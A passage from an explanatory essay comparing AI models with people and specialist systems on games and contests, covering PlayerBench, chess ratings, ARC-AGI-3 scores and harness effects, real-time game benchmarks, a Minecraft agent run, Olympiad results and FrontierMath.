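Jiang and colleagues measured the levelling-off on GameWorld only with reasoning switched off, so later training might have kept helping a model that reasons. The larger differences are unlikely to be noise, because the standard deviation of average progress was at most 2.5 points over four repeated evaluations without reasoning.

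More data gave diminishing returns, especially for the smaller model. The first 100,000 examples, about 6% of the total, produced 79% of the smaller model's final gain on PlayerBench, compared with 40% for the larger, nine-billion-weight model.

### People and general-purpose models on the same games

Jiang and colleagues also tested people and the strongest general-purpose models.

| Player | PlayerBench: progress | PlayerBench: tasks completed | GameWorld: progress |
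|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.4% | 51.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.4% | 36.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.9% | 38.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after Game2Player training | 31.2% | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% | 5.2% | 30.0% |

PlayerBench's human players were new to the games, while the GameWorld figure comes from an expert. The humans all played in real time, but the games paused for the models, which gave the models a considerable advantage.

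All these models come closer to people in partial progress than in completed tasks. On PlayerBench, GPT-6.1 Sol made 90% as much progress as the human players but completed only 75% as many tasks. For the trained Qwen model, the figures were 45% and 29%. If every game had the same number of tasks, the Qwen model's score would mean it finished 15% of tasks and got, on average, about 19% of the way through the rest.

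One would expect a shallow generalist to start many tasks and finish few, but an average of 19% could also come from an uneven profile like system B's.

Apart from people, the strongest players of these unfamiliar games were general-purpose models rather than agents trained specifically on games. Their advantage may come from much greater size and from broad training in language, images and code. Some of it may also come from training on text about the games. PlayerBench includes *Kingdom Rush*, a well-known tower-defense game with many written guides. A game that Jiang and colleagues held out of their own training may still be familiar to a model trained on text from the web.

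## Language models at chess, new puzzle games and real-time play

Web text covers chess about as thoroughly as it could cover any game, with the rules, millions of recorded games and a great deal of advice. If a general-purpose model trained on that text plays chess badly, the reason isn't a lack of training data about the game. Chess also has a long-established scale for measuring depth of ability.

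### Elo ratings

The Elo system gives each player a number and uses the difference between two numbers to predict results. Counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point, player A's expected score against player B is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A player should score 76% with a lead of 200 Elo points, 91% with 400, and 99% with 800. AlphaZero's 57% score against Stockfish in 2018 therefore corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points.

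After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected score. If the multiple is 20, a player with an expected score of 76% gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Ratings are comparable only among players who have played each other or are linked through shared opponents. So a rating of 1500 may reflect different levels of skill on a chess website, in a list of computer programs and in a league of language models.

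### Language models at chess

*LLM CHESS* (2025) first tested language models against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did best, while the others struggled to win more often than they lost. The lowest-ranked models lost all their games by breaking the rules of the test, either by making too many invalid actions or by taking too many turns of conversation.

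The strongest models then played a chess engine calibrated to ratings on the website chess.com. The best reached a rating of 758, about average for an online player. Models of that period were far better at other kinds of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, for instance, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest with one attempt at each.

Illegal moves make such results depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Suppose each move has a 95% chance of being legal and the model makes 40 moves per game. If one illegal move forfeits the game, the model will finish only 13% of its games without forfeiting. If the harness allows three independent attempts at each move, it will finish more than 99%. The same model could therefore look hopeless or passable depending on the rule.

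*ChessArena* (2025) measures these skills separately. In one task, the model gets a position and a square and must name the piece there and list its legal moves. In another, it must choose a single good move, which is compared with the choices of the engine Stockfish and given a quality of zero if illegal. In a third, it must solve puzzles that require a sequence of correct moves. In the conference version, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report that extra training brought Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, close to much larger reasoning models. So at least some of the weakness comes from a lack of practice at chess.

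An older experiment gives similar evidence. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, only on chess. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how good each legal move was in positions from ten million games. The network learned to predict these estimates, then played the legal move it rated highest, without looking ahead. With only 270 million weights, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

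The program considered only legal moves, so it could never forfeit a game by playing an illegal one, as a language model might, but that doesn't explain a difference this large. The experiment shows that a transformer can become very skilled at chess if its developers train it for that, though this one learned from a specialist program, as Gato did.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Language models now play one another in Game Arena, a public competition run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Its opening exhibition in 2025 had eight entrants, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. Chessdom reports that o3 won. The models received only text, had no tools, and played without software to check their moves.

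A knockout tournament is a poor way to find the best of eight players, because a model with a 60% chance of winning each match would win the tournament only 22% of the time. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* therefore described a separate ranking in which every model plays every other, with over a hundred matches planned for each pair. The first text-input ranking used at least 40 matches per pair.

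In a later ranking, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. Google says the models' written reasoning uses familiar chess ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. The ranking shows that language models are improving relative to one another, but it covers models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

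Specialist engines were still far ahead. At the time of the exhibition, Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* noted that the models were far below the level of the top engine championship, and reported that Stockfish had passed 3700. The difference between that rating and the language model's 758 is not a reliable measure of the gap, because the two ratings come from different scales. But even if the true gap were a thousand rating points smaller than that difference, the language model could expect to score only about one point in 70,000 games.

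By 2025, broad training had given some general-purpose models modest chess ability, as the shallow-first claim predicts for a single game, but many models hadn't reached even that level.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Some games, at the other extreme, are not described in any model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a collection of small puzzle games designed by the foundation's own studio. Each shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning, so both have to be worked out by trial and error.

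The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike any existing game. They checked whether two games were too similar by asking whether one short program could solve both. If that program needed less than half the code of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. The designers also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

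ARC Prize claims that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical person would finish all the games.

The score rewards economy as well as success. For each completed level, it compares the model's number of actions with the median among people who completed that level:

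Level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose people need ten actions for each level. A model that finishes the first level in ten actions, the second and third in twenty each, and then gets stuck receives:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 15%

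It completed 60% of the levels but scored only 15%. A model that completed only the easy first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
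| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

At release, the best model scored less than a tenth of what it would have earned by completing every first level at human efficiency. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.16% and completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

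The list also includes scores for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model infers a rule from a few finished examples and doesn't have to explore. Some models do well on ARC-AGI-2 but very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 scores 92.5% and 7.78%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores lower than GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but much higher on ARC-AGI-3, at 72.44%. No model on the list that scores below 83% on ARC-AGI-2 gets much above 10% on ARC-AGI-3.

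This seems to match the threshold view, which predicts that ability at unfamiliar tasks stays low until every component is in place. The ARC Prize Foundation divides the task into four skills, which are exploring, modelling the game, working out the goal, and planning. If success is closer to the product of the four than to their average, one weak skill is enough to keep the score low.

But the scoring rule would make even steady improvement look abrupt. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, and halving its actions raises the score to 100%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so a model that would have succeeded with more actions gets nothing.

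Individual games do seem to have something like a threshold. Once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, which ARC Prize calls a "more binary-like pattern". Before release, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even when they succeeded. There were still intermediate models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which could play some of the games. Between them they held the record for about two months, which left little time to study weak versions of the ability before stronger ones arrived.

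A high score may also reflect training on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on material from its two earlier tests. It cites a Gemini 3 model whose reasoning used the tests' numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 games private and made them unlike the 25 public ones. A company could still generate thousands of exploratory puzzle games and train a model on them. That would make ARC-AGI-3's games more familiar, though the model would still have to work out each one.

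### Why one model has two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private games. The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one action to the next.

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier steps, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model generates before it acts.

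| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness, where the model oddly did better with no effort than with low effort. The harnesses probably differ because success in these games depends on knowledge built up over many actions, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to recover the rules from its notes or work them out again. Across the games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

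Astra's notes were unusually dense. It invented a shorthand for each game, writing part of one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When a third harness let it run code, it wrote a small program to find routes through a maze, then others to handle combat and predict patrols' movements.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of AGI on the strength of the higher figure. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation had given a reason to be suspicious of scores achieved with a special harness. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The harness had supplied human insight that happened to suit the first game.

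The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategy for puzzle games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had already made this distinction when OpenAI argued that different settings would let GPT-5.6 Sol keep up with Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings.

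The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing companies' models, while the 99.9% score is closer to what a customer can get from this one. Retaining reasoning between moves is hardly an unfair advantage over people, who do it too. But the two scores don't belong on the same trend line. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that its results use either harness, and the running list doesn't show which one produced each score. Part of the rise since July may therefore come from better settings.

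With its hidden reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This measures depth against beginners, since everyone in the human sample was new to the game. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt and $5 for each game they finished.

### When the game keeps running

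Unlike in most video games, nothing happens in ARC-AGI-3 until the player acts, so a model can think for ten minutes about one key press. The designers chose this because they wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench to measure the difference. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including *Snake*, *Tetris* and a *Mario* platform game. The models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions, so they don't need to interpret images or operate a keyboard. While a model is deciding, its last action continues, so if Mario was running towards an enemy, he keeps running.

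Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a model built for choosing quickly from a fixed list. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types. When they kept running, it scored almost nothing:

| Model | Average response time | Average score in running games (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B (decision model) | 0.82 seconds | 16.62 |
| Jev (decision model) | 0.52 seconds | 13.51 |
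| GLiClass (decision model) | 0.40 seconds | 4.42 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed (language model) | 1.60 seconds | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (language model) | 7.72 seconds | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (language model) | 18.97 seconds | 1.51 |

In one recorded game of *Snake*, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and died because a response took 824 milliseconds. At that pace, a 19-second response would arrive after 28 moves.

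Speed alone isn't enough either. GLiClass answers faster than Jev but scores a third as much, and no model averaged above 16.62 on a scale where 100 is a reference target in each game. The test therefore shows that the fast models often choose badly and that the strong model acts too late.

Pan and colleagues then used GPT-6.1 Sol to improve Jev's play without slowing it down. GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures between games, tested corrections in paused copies of the games, and wrote short instructions for Jev, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in every type of game. GPT-6.1 Sol could evidently work out how to improve play in games it couldn't play live.

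Two other tests ran language models in both conditions:

| Test | Model | Game pauses | Game keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 visual minigames | GPT-6 Astra | 75.0% | 9.0% |
| 103 tasks in *Grand Theft Auto V* | GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1% | 39.8% |

In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had an AI system generate the minigames to cover six abilities that live play requires. Astra falls 91 percentage points short of a perfect score in live play, and pausing recovers 66 of those points, or nearly three-quarters. The remaining 25 points come from minigames that Astra fails even with time to think.

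*GTAGym* (2026) reports the smaller fall. In that test, pausing the game recovers only 37% of the shortfall, so most of it has some other cause. The controls may be one reason the fall is smaller. Each key press lasts at most a second, so a character may stand still while the model thinks, whereas in RealtimeBench the last action continues. A delay also does less harm in many open-city tasks than it does when a *Tetris* piece is falling.

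A slow model can still win if its opponents are slow too. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision and its rivals took four to seven. When this time counted against the game clock, GPT-5.5 still beat Claude Opus five games to three, with two draws. But the play was poor. Neither side scored many goals or points, and the average score fell from 0.121 to 0.016.

Response time may not belong in a measure of ability, since a company can shorten it by buying faster chips. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, avoids this problem by advancing the game a fixed amount for every token the model generates. The game still moves further ahead when a model thinks for longer, but the speed of the hardware no longer affects the result. This is a fairer way to compare models, though someone who wants a machine to drive a forklift still needs to know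 the actual delay.

### Minecraft in 27 hours

A model can avoid the problem by writing a program that acts for it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in a newly generated world and gave them one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon. Defeating the dragon is the closest thing *Minecraft* has to an ending, and it requires a long sequence of steps, including mining, crafting, collecting rare items in a second dimension, and finding a hidden portal to a third.

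The agents played without seeing the screen, by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open library that reports a character's surroundings and carries out commands such as walking somewhere or digging up a block. The game kept running while the models generated their output, and each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. But a running program can make a character dodge, eat or stay afloat within a fraction of a second, however long the model took to write it.

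The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and wrote 2,783 programs along the way. They divided up the work without being told to, and shared notes on hazards and on faults in their tools. One agent searched for the portal by throwing two of the game's magical eyes, which fly towards it, from different places and calculating where their paths crossed. Its estimate was 43 metres off. At list prices, the run cost $1,040, or $520 with an introductory discount.

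DreamerV3 needed up to 100 million steps of practice to find a diamond, which is an early stage of the same journey. Gemini 4 Argon had no special training for the game, so this is an impressive use of general ability. It is also a single run, and Faldor and colleagues set out how much help the agents had:

- Mineflayer reports the exact position of nearby blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, and a plugin plans routes. Human players have to do all this by eye.
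- The world was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage.
- The model already knew a great deal about *Minecraft* and Mineflayer from its training data.

The agents also died 605 times, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. They were persistent and well organised, but they fought the dragon poorly. That fight alone took nearly 14 hours. For more than seven of those hours, the agents attacked the dragon without dealing with the crystals that kept restoring its health, although standard advice for human players is to destroy the crystals first. The usual estimate is that a person needs about 45 hours to finish the game, but the fastest players need less than seven minutes.

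Faldor and colleagues believe this was the first time AI agents completed the game on their own with only a standard library. They mention two community projects in which AI had recently killed the dragon with more help. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed it on Normal difficulty, using 37 ready-made tools for the game.

### Strong in some games, weak in others

The OpenAI models released in September 2026 do very well on some games and very badly on others. Astra is close to perfect at ARC-AGI-3 but fails 91% of live minigames. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3 and made 90% as much progress as human newcomers in browser games that paused for it, but it made almost no progress in RealtimeBench. A shallow generalist like the imaginary System A, which scores 0.4 at everything, should have been mediocre at all of these.

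A defender of the shallow-first claim could answer that these models have broad ability and that slowness alone keeps it from showing everywhere. The paused scores and Jev's improvement under GPT-6.1 Sol's instructions both support this reply. If it is right, the unevenness could disappear quickly, because a faster version of the same model might improve at hundreds of live games at once.

Slowness doesn't explain all the failures, however. Astra fails a quarter of the minigames even when they pause while it thinks, and GPT-6.1 Sol fails 38% of the paused tasks in *Grand Theft Auto V*. Slowness can't explain the weak chess results either. The earlier models in *LLM CHESS* could see the whole position, and their opponents didn't move while they thought, but the best still played like an average amateur. A small transformer trained only on chess was far stronger.

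The training target explains both gaps better. For developers of general-purpose models, "general usefulness" has mostly meant usefulness to customers who type a request and wait, so they have had good reason to trade speed for better answers and less reason to spend training on chess. Jev's developers wanted fast choices, and their model beats GPT-6.1 Sol in live games but loses to it in most paused ones. If companies start to earn as much from robots or live assistants as from customers who can wait, response times should improve because developers will have more reason to train for speed.

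## Competition mathematics and programming: specialist systems and general models

Contest problems suit a model that needs time to think, because contestants have hours and the problems don't change while they work. Judges can also score the answers strictly. In both mathematics and programming, a more general model outscored a contest specialist within about a year. However, the general models had also practised heavily on problems of the same kind, so generality may not fully explain their higher scores.

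### The 2024 Olympiad: proofs that software can check

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports the results of two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems.

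AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one starts with the facts *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, and the goal of showing that *m* + *n* is even. One step rewrites the sum as 2*a* + 2*b*, and another rewrites it as 2(*a* + *b*), which finishes the proof.

Finding a proof is like winning a board game in which the remaining goals are the position and the valid steps are the moves. AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's learning algorithm to find proofs. A language model generates possible steps, a search explores them, and each proof it finds becomes training data for the model.

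People have written relatively few proofs in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove the translated statements, so even a mistranslated problem could be useful. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with an engine that derives facts about a diagram by fixed rules. Hard problems often need a point that isn't in the diagram, and the language model suggests where to put one. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system's formal language can express 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and that the system solves 84% of the full set. It therefore solves about 95% of the problems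 its language can express.

Together, the two systems solved four problems. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest of the contest, which only five students solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### The 2025 Olympiad: proofs in ordinary language

A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini Deep Think, a general model that reasons at length before answering. It read the official problems, followed several lines of reasoning at once and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. No software checked each step, so people had to read the proofs to find any mistakes. Luong and Lockhart (2025) give the results in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

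| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Level | Silver, one point below gold | Gold |
| Problems | Experts translated them into formal language | Official text |
| Time | From seconds to three days per problem | Within the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session |
| Graders | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both past IMO gold medallists | The IMO's own coordinators |

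OpenAI also claimed a gold-level result in 2025. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that OpenAI's model got the same score as Gemini and solved the same five problems. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reports that OpenAI announced the result before the date the organisers had requested.

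The difference between 28 and 35 points is one problem, and the two years had different problems. The change in method is better evidence of progress, because Gemini didn't need a translator or three days to solve the problems. But Luong and Lockhart say that Google DeepMind gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving, a selected collection of good solutions, and general hints for IMO problems. The organisers confirmed that its answers were correct but did not examine the system.

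OpenAI's entrant was also a research model, which a small team had developed separately from GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* describes the publicly available models of the time as far behind it. In the summer of 2025, gold-level mathematics therefore required more than the general training those models had received.

Specialist systems also remained very good at geometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents a program that adds points to diagrams by simple rules. It solved 28 of 30 past IMO problems, though even adding points at random solved 25. The program took no more than 20 seconds on each of the geometry problems it tried from 2024 and 2025.

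### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes a closer comparison, because both of its systems attempted the same six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The problems were divided into subtasks and worth 600 points in total, and contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

The specialist, o1-ioi, began as OpenAI's general reasoning model o1 and received more reinforcement learning on programming. OpenAI's engineers also designed a procedure for the contest:

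1. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Run them on 256 test inputs and group the programs that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups by a learned score and by the errors their programs make in tests.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The later model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning but used no such procedure. OpenAI gave it each complete problem, collected 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. While reasoning, o3 checked some of its own work, often by writing a simple but slow program and comparing its output with that of a faster one. It learned this technique in training, without engineers designing it.

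| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. With 50 submissions, o1-ioi finished at the 49th percentile of contestants. Its score with 10,000 submissions shows that it could often write a correct program, but it had trouble identifying which of its programs was correct.

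The comparison still isn't a clean test of generality. o1-ioi competed live, while OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, using a version with more recent training data. That data ended before the contest, and OpenAI searched it for copies of the problems, so o3 probably hadn't memorised the answers. But nobody reports how o3 would have scored with the hand-designed procedure, or how o1-ioi would have scored with as much training as o3.

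Ratings on Codeforces, a programming-contest website, help to separate these effects. o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1807, and adding the full procedure raised it to 2214, a gain about three times as large. Specialisation therefore raised o1's rating by 541 points, but an early version of o3, a stronger model, reached 2724 without the procedure.

Developers of weaker models have continued to use hand-designed procedures. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one, much like o1-ioi's, that brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold level at IOI 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another, which generates up to 2,000 programs per subtask in rounds of 40 and feeds the judges' verdicts from each round into the next.

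General reasoning models have also done well in live contests. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved a problem that no university team could.

### FrontierMath: from about 5% to 97.6%

Since then, general models have gone well beyond school contests. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by professional mathematicians, and its hardest set, Tier 4, is research-level. The model can run Python code and must submit an answer that software can check, such as a number or formula, but it doesn't have to prove the answer.

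When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | Original | About 5% |
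| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The three post-launch scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

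The first and last rows aren't strictly comparable because the test changed. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven on 12 June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An error in a problem or its official answer can make a correct solution score zero. If none of those 19 problems could be scored as solved, even a perfect model would have scored only about 62% on the original set. Under that assumption, counting only the other 31 problems would raise the launch score from 5% to about 8%, so the corrections explain very little of the overall rise. But it would raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to 61%, so the corrections may explain much of the apparent leap to GPT-5.5.

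Later models also had a higher limit on how much text they could process per problem. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, so there is no sign in these scores that the access gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. But the sets are small, and the hidden problems may be easier.

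With Tier 4 nearly exhausted, Epoch AI has moved on to unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The questions are stated in Lean, and an AI system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented an unreleased general model's new results on open problems, some with formal proofs. Lean, which the 2024 specialist depended on, is now used to check the work of the general models that followed it.

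### How much came from targeted practice?

The contest results compare a broadly trained model that received targeted practice with a narrower system, so they don't compare broad training alone with narrow training. The 2024 specialists also differed in how broadly they were trained. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, while Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry 2's language model from scratch on artificial geometry problems. Narrow training was therefore enough for expert geometry, but AlphaProof's results don't show that it would be enough for algebra or number theory.

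Smaller experiments can vary the targeted training while keeping the base model the same. Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) further trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model, only on mathematics. They trained one version to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
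|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The version trained by imitation and the version trained by reinforcement learning both became much better at mathematics, but imitation damaged other skills while reinforcement learning preserved or improved them. Training on mathematics can therefore improve other skills, depending on the training method.

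However, the benefit outside reasoning tasks was small. Huan and colleagues average each test's percentage gain over the base model. About 88% of the total gain in the four non-reasoning tests comes from one test of conversational questions, on which the base model scored only 10%. Instruction-following hardly changed.

Some gains of this kind may also come from learning to present answers properly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the transfer from finding counterexamples to ordinary mathematics. But on the MATH-500 benchmark, imitation training had already raised the score from 13% to 55%, and reinforcement learning added only ten points. The starting score is suspiciously low, since another Qwen3 model of the same size scored 71.6% in a different study before any extra training.

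*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the target of training matters. The researchers gave copies of Qwen3-4B-Base the same amount of reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat, where a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, scored its responses. A third was trained on an equal mix of the two, with the reward model scoring all responses.

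| Practice | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, and it improved conversation far more. Most of the gain on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting, since badly formatted answers were rare from the start.

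This result is encouraging for developers who want a generalist, since training for a broad target sacrificed very little performance in mathematics. But it casts some doubt on the claim that the training target determines which skills develop. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of the ability and that brief practice of almost any kind brought it out.

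Training on mathematics still had a small advantage on AIME, the hardest of these tests, and targeted training may matter more as problems get harder. Even the best copy of the model scored only 14.3% on AIME, so the experiment can't show what a gold-level system needs. The gains from o1 to o3 suggest that ability continues to deepen with much more reinforcement learning.

Transfer may also work better from mathematics to programming than the other way round. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but training on programming helped little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, which makes the reward less reliable. *GlyphBench* (2026) also found that learning from programming problems was slower and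 noisier than learning from mathematics.

### Elite mathematics and ordinary mistakes

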